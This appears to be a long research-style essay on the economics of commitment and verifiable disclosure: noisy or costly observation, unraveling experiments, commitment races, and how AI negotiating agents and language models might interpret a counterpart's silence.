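Nine years earlier, Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, had found the same problem when looking is free but slightly unreliable. Suppose a check gives the wrong answer one time in 100. A responder that is certain the demander is bound will treat any contrary report as an error and yield anyway. The demander expects this, so it has no reason to bind itself.

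Bagwell's result holds when any signal could follow any move and the second mover has a single best reply to each move. The equilibria without randomising are then the same as if both players moved at the same time. In these equilibria, a first mover whose choice is visible 99.9% of the time gains no more from commitment than one whose choice is invisible.

### Why a few fakes keep the responder reading

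Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. Bagwell's example has such an equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation whenever the noise is small. Várdy found that randomising also preserves the full value of commitment when looking lowers the observer's payoff by a small enough amount.

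In the division of 100, with checks costing 1, this equilibrium has 95% of demanders binding themselves and the other 5% sending fakes. The responder checks one file in four and yields to the rest unread. A demander that binds itself gets 70 − 5 = 65. One that sends a fake gets 50 if the responder checks and 70 if it doesn't, which also averages 65. The responder gets 30 by yielding unread, and by checking it gets

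0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 50 − 1 = 30.

Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, and demanders do as well as they would if checking were free. The responder has a reason to check occasionally because some demanders fake their commitments, and most demanders have a reason to bind themselves because the responder might check. If checking costs c, the share of bound demanders is 1 − c/20, and the arrangement works until c reaches 12.

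In a third equilibrium, only one demander in 30 binds itself. The responder checks 79% of files and holds out against the rest. Demanders average 50, so they gain nothing from commitment.

Theorists disagree about which outcome to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's selection theory picks the equilibrium that preserves commitment. *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?* (Schlag and Oechssler, 2000) instead models players who learn or evolve over time, and almost all the processes in the paper lead to the outcome without commitment.

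Experiments so far favour commitment. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had economics students play a game much like Bagwell's example. A leader who committed earned 4.80 if the follower gave way, compared with 3.20 in the outcome Bagwell predicts. Each version of the game had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who met a new partner in each of five rounds.

| Wrong signals | Leaders who committed in round 1 | Leaders who committed in round 5 |
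|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

With 10% noise, the first round slightly resembled Bagwell's prediction, but leaders committed more often as they gained experience. Followers mostly believed the signal. The groups were small, and the students couldn't choose whether to receive the signal. In a later experiment by Morgan and Várdy, followers had to pay to look, and commitment kept its value only when the price was low.

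### When randomising doesn't help

Randomising works in the division of 100 because demanders have only two choices and can be indifferent between them. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, studied contests such as lobbying, where each side can spend any amount. Whatever a lobbyist expects its rival to do, one level of spending is the most profitable, so the lobbyist always chooses it and never randomises. The rival can therefore work out the amount without looking, and the advantage of moving first disappears in every equilibrium, even if looking costs almost nothing.

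Commitment keeps its value in tournaments, where the second player can pay to see the result of the first player's effort. A long jumper may know exactly how hard a rival will try and still find it worthwhile to see how far the rival jumped, because luck also affects the distance.

Commitments can have this element of luck too. Suppose every demander tries to bind itself, but one attempt in ten fails because of a programming error. Checking a file is then worth 20 × 0.1 = 2 to the responder and costs 1, so the responder checks every file. A demander averages 63 after costs if it tries to bind itself and 50 if it doesn't, so every demander tries. Neither side has to randomise, because the responder is looking for errors it can't predict.

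Morgan and Várdy (2013) extended the negative result to standard models of competing firms. They also found that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational, for example if they usually but not always choose the better option. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) let the second player buy either rougher or more precise information. If the first player is the favourite to win, there is again an equilibrium with randomising that preserves the value of commitment.

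Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, explain these results with a single condition. If the second mover can choose whether to look, or whether to act on what it sees, commitment is valuable only when the second mover could learn something by looking. They think this condition nearly always holds in practice, since people are rarely certain of someone else's preferences, beliefs or good sense.

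In the division of 100, a little uncertainty can be enough to make the responder check. Suppose 4 demanders in 100 are bound for reasons unrelated to this negotiation. Even if no other demander binds itself, a check is now worth 1.2, which is more than the 1 it takes to check, so the responder no longer holds out without reading the proof. The other demanders expect to be checked and bind themselves too, until 95% are bound, which is now the only equilibrium. The responder ends up with 30, but would have had 48 if it could have kept itself from looking.

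### Refusing to look

Information can hurt the party that receives it if others know that party is informed. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer illustrate this with two firms that each choose how much to produce. If the second firm can't see the first one's choice, each earns 6. If it can, and the first firm knows this, the first firm commits to a large output and earns 7, while the second cuts back and earns 2.

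The paper then considers a first firm that knows only the probability that its rival can see its choice. The firm acts as if no one were looking when that probability is below two-thirds, and commits itself when the probability is above three-quarters. In between, it randomises, and a second firm that can see earns 3.33 on average, compared with 2.67 for one that can't. The second firm benefits from seeing the choice but loses when its rival expects it to see.

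In the division of 100, a responder can exploit this by making it known that it never reads proofs and always holds out. A demander that knows this before binding itself has no reason to bind, because binding would leave it with −5, while an even split brings 50. The responder then gets 50 instead of the 30 it would get if it read proofs and every demander bound itself.

Not reading proofs works only if the demander knows about this policy before it binds itself. If it finds out afterwards, both sides get 0. A responder that never reads proofs therefore averages 50(1 − x), where x is the share of demanders that bind themselves anyway. This is better than 30 as long as x is below 40%. If only one demander in five would bind itself when facing a responder that reads proofs, that responder averages 46, and not reading is better only if x is below 8%.

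Refusing to read the proof is much riskier when a failed negotiation brings a large loss. If the responder also lost 950 when a negotiation failed, refusing would beat a payoff of 30 only if fewer than 2% of demanders were bound anyway.

Demanders may also doubt the policy, because the responder has a reason to break it. Once a demander is bound, the responder gets 30 instead of 0 by reading the proof and yielding. "I never read proofs" is therefore an unproven claim, which a responder that secretly reads them also has good reason to make.

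But the demander doesn't have to believe the claim completely. If s is the chance that the responder will read the proof and yield, the demander binds itself only when

70s − 5 > 50, that is, when s > 0.79.

The responder only has to persuade demanders that it has at least a 21% chance of ignoring their proof. An AI agent might do this by showing that its software can't open attachments, or that its owner rewards it only for even splits. A human negotiator might be hard to reach.

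### Who wants to look?

A buyer has the opposite interest. In the delivery example, suppose sellers can bind themselves for 5 and buyers can check for free. If a buyer is known to read proofs, sellers bind themselves and the buyer gains 30. If the buyer is known never to read them, sellers have no reason to bind themselves, so the buyer doesn't pay in advance and there is no trade.

| | Known to read proofs | Known never to read them |
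|---|---|---|
| Responder facing a demand for 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Buyer offered a promise to deliver | 30 | 0 |

Buyers therefore want sellers to know that they check, and may install software or hire an inspector to make checking easier. If checking takes even a little effort, some sellers still cheat, as in the market that settled at about 90% bound. But neither side wants the other to stop checking altogether, and an honest seller can help by making its proof easier to read.

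Leskelä's *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020) concludes from this difference that AI systems may find it much easier to make cooperative commitments than to extort each other, because the target of a threat has little reason to help verify it. The threatening system could still commit privately, but Leskelä calls this unwise.

The argument is strongest for proofs that need the target's active help, such as letting an agent into a shared enclave or running a long series of tests on a copy. It also applies to outside verifiers. Leskelä imagines several AI systems jointly building a much more capable one to check their commitments to each other. The builders would have good reason to forbid using it for extortion, since most of them would expect to lose from threats.

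Leskelä makes an exception for "dumber mechanisms", simple automatic devices such as a weapon that fires when a sensor detects an attack. An opponent can understand such a device from the outside, much as a driver can see a steering wheel fly out of an oncoming car. These devices suit destructive threats but can't easily represent the terms of a complicated trade, so the exception applies mostly to the commitments that targets would least like to see. They also handle unplanned events badly. Unusual weather, for example, has nearly caused nuclear warning systems to trigger launches by mistake.

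How well a responder can protect itself by not looking depends on the kind of proof. It can leave a file unopened, but it will probably notice a public deposit that its bank, its lawyer and the press all mention. The sender may also put the news in the first line of a message, before the responder can ignore it. If demanders expect the news to get through, a policy of ignoring it won't deter them.

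### When both sides can prove it

Until now, only the demander could bind itself. Suppose each side can bind itself for free to refuse less than 70, and both have perfect proof. If neither binds itself, they split the 100 evenly. If only one does, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both do, they get nothing. Schelling's bargainers were in this position when each signed a final offer before the other's letter arrived.

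Each side would like to bind itself first and let the other see that it has, a situation called the *commitment race*. An agent that waits to learn about the other's commitments may have to accept 30, so it has a reason to bind itself earlier, when it knows less. Two agents that both reason this way may bind themselves before either has heard of the other.

Morgan and Várdy note that economists once used a similar argument to explain why rivals in a contest should move at the same time, since they would all race to be first. Later work found that in some contests the weaker side wants to move first and the stronger side would rather wait, so they can settle into an order. The two sides dividing 100 can't do this, because each gets 70 by binding itself first and 30 by coming second.

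Suppose the two sides must decide at the same time and have no way to agree on who goes first. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each binds itself 40% of the time. Binding brings 70 if the other side is free to yield, for an average of 0.6 × 70 = 42. Staying flexible brings an average of 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 50 = 42. In 16% of negotiations, both sides are bound and get nothing. If commitments could not be proven, neither side would gain by binding itself and both would get 50.

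Better proof doesn't prevent these breakdowns, because if both sides are already bound, they only learn from exchanging proofs that no deal is possible. Clifton argues that artificial general intelligences will sometimes have to bind themselves while unsure what others have committed to, however well they can prove commitments and disclose information.

Clifton's warning that more credible commitments could lead to greater losses also applies to this example. Suppose a proof convinces a flexible counterpart only some of the time. When it doesn't, perhaps because the counterpart didn't look at it, the counterpart holds out and both sides get 0.

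| Chance that a proof convinces | Chance that each side binds itself | Negotiations that break down | Average for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 50 |
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 44.8 |
| 90% | 32.5% | 15% | 42.5 |
| 100% | 40% | 16% | 42 |

At 70%, binding isn't worth the risk, so neither side does it and nothing is lost. As proofs become more convincing, each commitment is less likely to fail, but both sides commit more often and the total damage grows. This result depends on both sides being able to make demands. When only the demander could bind itself, perfect proof prevented every breakdown.

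Commitments that depend on the other side's commitments could reduce the damage. Suppose an agent commits to refusing less than 70, except that it will accept an even split with anyone who has proven a commitment with the same exception. Two such agents would get 50 each, and neither could gain by switching to an unconditional demand, because it would then get 0. The proof shows each agent that the exception applies. The arrangement still fails against an agent that committed unconditionally before it knew such exceptions existed.

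Clifton also describes *surrogate goals*, which aim to make failed threats less harmful rather than less frequent. Designers would build an AI system to respond to threats of some harmless act (Clifton's example is simulating clouds) just as it would to threats against what its owner values. An opponent could then get the same concessions by threatening to simulate clouds, and if the bargaining failed, carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. The opponent would first have to believe that the system responds this way, so its designers would need a proof that the opponent was willing to read.

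## Do people, firms and language models treat silence as bad news?

People treat silence as bad news, but in laboratory experiments they often underestimate how bad the news is. This evidence is indirect, because it mostly concerns quality and other facts that the sender didn't choose, rather than commitments. Some of the best firms also stay silent, which makes firms' silence harder to interpret. No published experiment seems to test what language models infer when an agent could have proven a commitment and didn't. The figures for demanders and sellers are again illustrative.

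### Five numbers in a laboratory

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 212 students at New York University play a game much like the market with five sellers. In each round, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it to one player, the sender. The sender could report the number or say nothing, but couldn't lie. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed higher.

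The students played 45 rounds with changing partners, and the computer assigned roles at random each round, so nearly everyone soon had experience as the sender. They didn't find out the number or their earnings after each round.

Every sender had proof that was free to show and impossible to forge. In theory, senders should report every number above 1, and receivers who see no report should guess 1.

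| Number drawn | How often senders reported it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% |
| 2 | 40.8% |
| 3 | 88.6% |
| 4 or 5 | More than 97.7% |

Disclosure unraveled most of the way and then stopped near the lowest numbers. The numbers that senders withheld averaged 1.58, but receivers guessed 2.02 on average when a sender stayed silent. Silence brought a guess of about 2, so a sender with a 2 had no reason to report it.

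Senders responded well to this. When they had a 1, 3, 4 or 5, one choice clearly paid better than the other, and the average student chose the worse one only 5.3% of the time. In the published version, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) add that how much senders withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and that these expectations were accurate on average.

Receivers did worse. The most profitable response to silence was to guess 1.5, and 55% of the students never did so. About 18% of guesses were 3, which is what someone would guess if silence carried no information. Jin and colleagues considered random mistakes, risk aversion and concern for the other player's earnings as explanations, but rejected them in favour of poor inference. Since disclosure cost nothing, the shortfall in this game comes mainly from the receivers.

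Assuming the worst wasn't the best policy either. About a fifth of guesses were 1, but a guess of 1 is too low when senders with a 2 often stay silent. The best guess depends on what senders actually withhold, and in this game they withheld more than the theory predicts.

The mistakes also cost little. Compared with guessing 1.5, a guess of 2 cost a receiver about 1.4 cents and a guess of 3 about 13 cents. The guesses of 2 are therefore little evidence of how carefully people would think if more money were at stake, though low stakes explain the guesses of 3 less well. Reporting and guessing did not differ significantly in a second run with 120 people at Harvard, only 55% of them undergraduates.

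### What makes people more suspicious?

Experience helps if people can see the results. When Jin and colleagues gave players full feedback after each round, behaviour moved towards full disclosure. They contrast their main design with earlier experiments, most of which had given full feedback and found similar results.

A 1989 experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey is probably the best case of near-complete unraveling among those earlier studies. Sellers decided whether to reveal the quality of an asset before buyers bid for it. Jin and colleagues report that both the prices and the quality of the unrevealed assets unraveled. This is impressive because the most optimistic bidder tends to win an auction, which ought to help sellers who hide something. But this was a laboratory market in which every seller had proof and could show it at no cost.

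Telling receivers about past behaviour has been less successful. In one version of the secret-number game, receivers learned the average number that senders had reported. This had no effect, which is unsurprising because the average doesn't reveal which numbers the silent senders had. In another version, receivers saw how often senders had reported each number. The 2015 draft found that this improved guesses and increased disclosure, but a 2018 revision found no significant change. The abstract of the published version by Jin and colleagues mentions only repeated feedback.

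In bargaining, a responder can learn whether a demander was bluffing only by holding out. If it held out six times and all six demanders settled, it could be fairly confident that yielding was a mistake, because if 40% of demanders refused to settle, six in a row would settle less than 5% of the time. But if the demanders were bound, the responder would lose 30 each time it held out.

Buyers see whether the goods arrive, so they should learn what a seller's silence means sooner than responders learn what a demander's silence means, even if both start equally naive.

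How disclosure is presented might also matter. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, which builds on the secret-number game, starts from the finding that people do better on problems with many possible cases when something directs their attention to each case. It suggests that seeing what a sender discloses about several attributes may help a receiver think about those it leaves out. If so, a seller that proves it will deliver on time and in full, but not that it will give refunds, would arouse more suspicion about refunds than a seller that proves nothing.

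### Binding oneself to a reporting rule

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) reports a second experiment, which compares provable statements directly with unprovable ones. The paper uses "commitment" in a different sense. Before learning the facts, a sender binds itself to a rule for what it will report, rather than to an action such as refusing an offer or delivering goods.

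An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones, and a computer draws one ball. The receiver earns $2 for guessing its colour correctly, while the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. Before the draw, the sender publicly chooses a reporting rule, which may involve chance, such as reporting a blue ball half the time. After seeing the ball, the sender can privately change the rule. The computer then picks the message using the original rule with probability 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the version of the game, and otherwise using the changed one.

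In three of the six versions, the sender could only report the true colour or send a blank message. In the other three, it could report either colour, whatever the computer had drawn. Each of the 384 students played 25 rounds of one version and learned the full result of every round.

A sender that can't change its reporting rule can make silence look better than it would under unraveling. Suppose one ball in three is red, the rest are blue, and the sender wins if the receiver guesses red. The sender can only report truthfully, and it commits to staying silent whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue. Half of the silent draws are then red, so the receiver may as well guess red after silence, and the sender wins two times in three. If the sender could change the rule after seeing a red ball, it would report the colour to make sure of winning. Receivers would expect this and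 treat silence as a sign of blue.

Binding should have the opposite effect when senders can lie. An unbound sender will say "red" every time, so its message carries no information, but a binding rule can make the message partly informative.

To measure how much information senders gave, the researchers correlated the ball's colour with the guess an ideal receiver would make. A correlation of 1 means that this receiver could always tell the colour, and 0 means that the messages didn't help.

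| Chance that the original rule applies | Truthful or blank: predicted | Truthful or blank: observed | Any message: predicted | Any message: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The first row comes closest to comparing proof with a bare claim. Senders revealed nearly everything when their messages had to be true, but messages that could be false gave receivers no useful information. Senders may have disclosed more here than in the secret-number game because the students received full feedback. Another possible reason is that this game had only two colours, so no sender had news only slightly better than the worst, as someone holding a 2 did in the secret-number game.

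In the last row, theory predicts the same amount of information under both sets of messages, but students sent far more when they couldn't lie. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this difference to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders behaved as if their rule didn't bind them. These senders revealed a red ball when hiding it would have served them better, or said "red" so often that the word meant little. Receivers also made mistakes, but they reacted to persuasive messages in much the same way under both sets, so the senders seem mainly responsible for the difference.

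Receivers did give less weight to an announced rule when the sender could still go back on it. Some rules made silence more likely to mean red than blue. When rules always applied, receivers guessed red 56 percentage points more often under these rules than under less favourable ones. When rules applied only one time in five, the difference was 14 points. However, the experimenters told receivers exactly how likely a rule was to apply, so senders did not have to prove that they were bound.

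A company that runs many agents could try to exploit a reporting rule. Suppose it runs 100 demanders, 20 of which are bound but can't prove it. The company publicly commits to a rule under which the 20 bound demanders and 30 of the unbound ones claim to be bound, while the other 50 admit that they aren't. Two in five of the claims to be bound are then true, which is just enough to make the responder yield.

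| | No proof and no rule | Reporting rule | Every bound demander proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, per demander | 40 | 60 | 54 |
| Responder, per meeting | 40 | 40 | 46 |

The company does best by telling a limited number of lies. But it now has to prove that it follows the rule, even though each of the 50 demanders that admit they are unbound would earn 20 more by claiming to be bound. If the responder doubts that the company follows the rule, the claims become worthless again.

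### Restaurants, business schools and films

Outside the laboratory, nobody can remove the costs of disclosure or stop customers from learning about quality in other ways. Fréchette and colleagues cite food labels and restaurant hygiene cards as cases where researchers found that markets did not fully unravel.

Some firms stay silent even when they have good news. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a 2018 study by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that restaurants with the very best hygiene ratings withheld them, while others with fairly good ratings disclosed theirs to stand out from worse restaurants, according to a summary on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018). The blog describes a similar pattern in Luca and Smith's 2015 study of business schools, in which top schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely.

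Both patterns fit countersignalling, so the shortfall may come from the best firms' strategy rather than from customers' mistakes. Alternatively, everyone may already know which business schools are famous, so the best ones gain little by saying so. Either way, a student who assumed that a silent school was among the worst could be badly wrong.

Distributors sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first, a practice known as a cold opening. Jin and colleagues report that Brown, Camerer and Lovallo found in 2012 that consumers underestimate how bad a sign this is. Filmgoers seem to make the same mistake as the students who guessed too high, so a distributor can profit from keeping a weak film away from reviewers.

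Disclosure costs are a third explanation. If they are as large and varied as Bertomeu and his co-authors estimated for earnings forecasts, investors may be right not to be alarmed by a company's silence, and a failure of unraveling isn't always evidence that people are naive.

Firms may also stay silent about good news because disclosing it now would make a later silence harder to explain, according to a 2011 theory by Grubb that Jin and colleagues describe. An agent with a real commitment could likewise have a good reason to keep quiet about it. Suppose a demander is bound in half of its negotiations and can always prove it. If it never offers proof, responders can't tell whether it is bound, so they yield every time and it averages 70. If it offers proof whenever it is bound, its silence in the other half reveals that it isn't, and its average falls to 60.

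### How expensive is it to misread silence?

How much a responder loses by ignoring silence depends on how many demanders are bound. Suppose all bound demanders show proof, but the responder ignores silence and relies on its prior. If 20 demanders in 100 are bound, the responder holds out against the silent ones anyway, so it loses nothing. If half are bound, it yields to the unbound half and misses the 10 per meeting it would have gained by being sceptical.

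The mistake can cost a buyer more. Suppose seven sellers in ten are bound and prove it, and the goods cost 50 in advance. A buyer that ignores silence will also pay the other three, since its prior of 0.7 is above the 0.625 it needs. It gains 30 from each bound seller and loses 50 to each of the others, for an average of 6. Buying only from sellers with proof would bring it 21. (The others never deliver in this example, though some might in practice.)

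The secret-number game also hints at how demanders might treat commitments of different strengths. A demander whose deposit makes it refuse anything below 70 has a lot to gain by showing it. One whose deposit makes it refuse only offers below 52 is more like a sender with a 2. If responders tend to overestimate silent demanders, the second demander may do better to hide its deposit and let them imagine a larger one. Demanders with strong commitments would then commonly prove them, while those who stayed silent would often have weak commitments, as well as none at all.

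### What would language models do?

The closest experiments with language models leave out the choice to stay silent. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, models submit programs that the other side can read. Duclaux and colleagues compared programs with more and less information about each other, but that doesn't show how a program would treat a counterpart's decision to hide its code. Studies of whether models keep their promises begin after the other side has decided whether to rely on the promise.

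Models might make fewer mistakes than the students. They don't get bored over 45 rounds, and a developer can instruct them to work out every reason why an agent might be silent. Their training data probably also includes many explanations of unraveling, which has been in economics textbooks for decades.

That last advantage could cause a different mistake. A model that has learned to treat silence as the worst news might do so even when many bound agents cannot prove their commitment. This can leave a responder worse off than yielding to everyone would. Some people in the secret-number game were too suspicious, but more were too trusting, and there is no good reason to expect models to err in the same proportions.

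A test would therefore need cases where silence should lead to different decisions. An experimenter could give a model the payoffs from the division of 100, tell it how many demanders are bound and how many of those show proof, and then have it respond to a demander who shows none.

| Demanders that are bound | Share of those that show proof | Responder that ignores silence | Responder that always assumes the worst | Best decision |
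|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | Holds out | Holds out | Hold out |
| 60% | 100% | Yields | Holds out | Hold out |
| 60% | 30% | Yields | Holds out | Yield |

A model could pass the first case without understanding anything about silence. A model that ignores silence would fail the second, and one that applies the textbook result everywhere would fail the third. The experimenter should also ask the model to estimate the chance that the demander is bound. In the published study by Jin and colleagues, students' guesses were closely related to their stated beliefs, but a model's choices might not match the probability it states.

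Two hundred runs of the same model with the same prompt would also lack the range of habits of thought found among two hundred students. The runs would give a precise picture of that model and that prompt, and perhaps of little else. The experimenter would have to vary the model, the wording and the size of the stakes before drawing a general conclusion.

Because of this lack of variety, a change to one widely used model could also alter what many other agents in a real market choose to prove. Senders in the secret-number game faced a mix of trusting and suspicious receivers, whose guesses averaged about 2. If every receiver were instead a copy of one model that guessed 3 after silence, senders with a 1 or a 2 would stay silent. If an update lowered that guess to 1, every sender with a number above 1 would report.

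Demanders with access to the responder's model might not have to wait and see how the responder reacts. They can test the model with silence, a bare claim and a proof to find out which works best. The students had to guess what receivers would do and were right on average. A demander with a copy of the responder's model could be much more accurate, although the responder's private instructions might still make it act differently from the copy.

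An experiment about commitments would also have to let some demanders choose whether to bind themselves. In the laboratory studies, a computer drew the number or the ball, so a silent sender was hiding something it had received by chance. The experimenter could run one version of the game in which the computer assigns commitments and another in which demanders buy them, then test whether the responding model is more suspicious of silence in the second, as it should be.
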